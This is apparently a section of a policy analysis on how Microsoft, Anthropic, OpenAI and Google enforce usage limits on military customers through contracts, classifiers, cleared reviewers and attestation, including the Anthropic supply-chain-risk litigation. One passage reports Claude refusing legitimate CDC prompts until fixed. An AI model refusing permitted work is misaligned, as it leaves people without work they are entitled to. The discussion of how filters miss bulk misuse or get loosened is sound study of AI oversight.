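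### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In later reporting, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian identified the unit as Unit 8200 and said the recordings were held in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

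Microsoft therefore ran the machines itself, but it does not read customers' files in this kind of investigation. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers had to work from Microsoft's own business records, which included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

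Those records supported parts of the Guardian's account. They included information on the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and the amount of storage it was using in the Netherlands. But Microsoft investigated only because of the article, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The recordings were probably gone by then, because the Guardian's sources said the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Smith wrote that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and that the review was continuing.

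A content filter on the AI services might not have detected the breach sooner, because a request to translate one call doesn't show how many other calls the unit has recorded. Billing records were more useful because bulk collection uses a lot of storage.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's terms for the department forbade two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They permitted some uses that its ordinary terms do not, such as offensive cyber operations.

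The department and its contractors used Anthropic's model, Claude, on partner companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's terms of use as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

Anthropic could still ask questions, but doing so hurt the company. Bot Mutiny recounts that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that he had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary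 negotiating with Anthropic, still wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". A supplier that expects to ask such questions should have a contract clause that makes them routine.

Anthropic could also refuse new terms. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to direct autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

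On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

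The department issued a designation under each of two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August the district court in California ruled that the department had broken it and had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

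The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found that Anthropic's training of each version was enough. It did not require a bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

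The majority's reading would be awkward for an owner that licenses weights on the condition that the customer runs a filter. The owner openly keeps the power to withhold a decryption key, and a customer could describe that as manipulating the software to deny its function. The court did not consider such an arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar question about a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills.

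Safeguards that block legitimate work can also count against the supplier. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The district court found nothing in the record to suggest malice or negligence. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the appeals court cited earlier refusals of government requests to support the designation, even though Anthropic had resolved them.

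On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

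The first designation is under a permanent injunction and the second remains in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael said on television on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", as quoted in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on the blog Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions in the court record. The same post, citing CNBC, reports that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

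### OpenAI and the Department of War

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

OpenAI runs the safeguards itself. The department uses the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack. OpenAI does not put the models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those on a vehicle or drone) or supply versions without safety training.

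According to OpenAI, this design lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the limits, "including running and updating classifiers". OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts they can read. If the department sent a million requests a day and the classifiers flagged one in 200, there would be 5,000 to review. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could check 240 in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would need 21 reviewers.

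If OpenAI finds a breach, it can change the classifiers or end the contract. A cleared employee might have trouble reporting a breach, because the evidence could be classified and the executive who decides on termination might not be cleared to see it. OpenAI doesn't describe a procedure for this.

Most of the debate has been about whether the contract matches the three limits. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics could object that this forbids only what the department's own rules already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. No classifier can decide whether a given weapon needs human control under a directive from 2023, so lawyers have to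 interpret this clause.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the weapon itself. Relying on a remote model is an obstacle for a missile that has to work when its radio is jammed, but less of one for a drone with a good connection, which could send images to the model and receive instructions back. The classifiers would then have to recognise what the images were for.

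OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March after public criticism, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes. The amendment rules out domestic surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies. Without it, the department could have bought records it could not collect itself. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

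However, the new language forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Amodei refused the department's terms partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The amendment doesn't clearly cover such accidental collection, and a filter that processes only text can't distinguish it from deliberate collection.

Amodei, who was also the best-known critic of the safeguards, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum published by the news site The Information. He runs a competitor that had just lost the department's business, and the memorandum as the court summarised it doesn't include a technical test of the classifiers. OpenAI's own account is no stronger as evidence, because it dates from the day after the agreement and describes a plan without results. In late April, Reuters still counted OpenAI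 among the suppliers of models for classified use.

### Google's classified agreement

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the department use its Gemini models in classified work. The terms are less certain than in the other cases because most public information about them comes from one article in The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) separately confirmed, through an unnamed source, that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

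The clause on safety settings has weaker support because the many articles that mention it rely on a single source, The Information. The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story, cites that outlet's report that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* and Axios also attribute the clause to The Information.

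Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the agreement also contains limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models. These reports do not specify who runs the servers or what Google can see. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal because they worried that the company could not monitor its models in a classified environment. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

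Google responded publicly that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The statement leaves open what happens if the government asks for a looser filter.

The government might have good reasons to ask for weaker safeguards. A toxin filter would repeatedly block an analyst who studies chemical weapons, much as Claude refused requests from the CDC's staff. But if the reports are right, the contract lets the government call for weaker safeguards and doesn't let Google forbid a lawful use. Attestation would not change that, since Google itself would approve the looser filter, but it would leave a dated record of each change. To keep some limits fixed, Google would have to exclude them from the adjustment clause before signing.

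When Axios reported on the agreement, Congress was far from passing its own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, which would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider a decision. Software could enforce the wait but could not ensure that the operator used it to consider the decision.

### Running the safeguards or attesting them

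None of the four suppliers is known to have used attested key release in these cases. Microsoft ran an ordinary cloud service, Anthropic relied on a contract, OpenAI describes its safeguards in detail without mentioning attestation, and the reports on Google do not describe how the models run.

OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest alternative to attestation. The owner runs both the model and the filter, so its staff can look up which filter is running. The owner needs no proof that someone else loaded the filter, because the customer never has the weights or an administrator's login.

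| | The owner runs the safeguards | The operator runs them under attestation |
|---|---|---|
| How the owner knows the filter is on | Its own staff installed it and can inspect it | The measurement matched when the broker released the key or renewed the lease |
| Time to replace a weak filter | As long as the fix takes to build | The same, plus a lease or a delivery |
| What the owner can learn about requests | Whatever the contract and security clearances allow | Only what the measured program reports |
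| Who could still remove the filter | The owner's staff, or the company that runs the hardware | Someone who controls the approved values or breaks the hardware |
| What the customer has to accept | The owner can change or stop the service at any moment | The software stays as approved, but the key may lapse |

The owner's direct control matters most when someone finds a new jailbreak, because the owner doesn't have to wait for other organisations to install the fix. The owner can also link requests from different accounts and days, if the customer allows it to keep them.

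Having the owner run the model works less well where the owner's staff can't go. A ship at sea or an isolated command post needs the model on its own machines, and OpenAI's agreement excludes such devices. An owner can send cleared employees to live near an isolated data centre, as Google's terms for its air-gapped system in effect require, but doing this for 30 hospitals would be expensive.

The owner may also run its service on someone else's hardware. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. An owner renting cloud machines can run its service inside TEEs and check the attestation itself, which combines the two approaches.

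Attestation could also protect the customer. A department that feared changes during an operation could require the service to run only software whose measurement it had approved, though this would slow OpenAI's classifier updates. The approved software could still contain a refusal that neither side had noticed in testing, and approving the current version would not have addressed the appeals court's concern about future versions.

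The department's treatment of the two companies suggests that technical control was not the main obstacle. Michael objected to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", yet by OpenAI's account the department then let OpenAI run and update its own classifiers, which gives OpenAI more control over a working system than Anthropic had. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. If that is right, an attested filter would not have saved Anthropic's agreement, because the department would have had to accept the two restrictions before anyone could build them into a filter.
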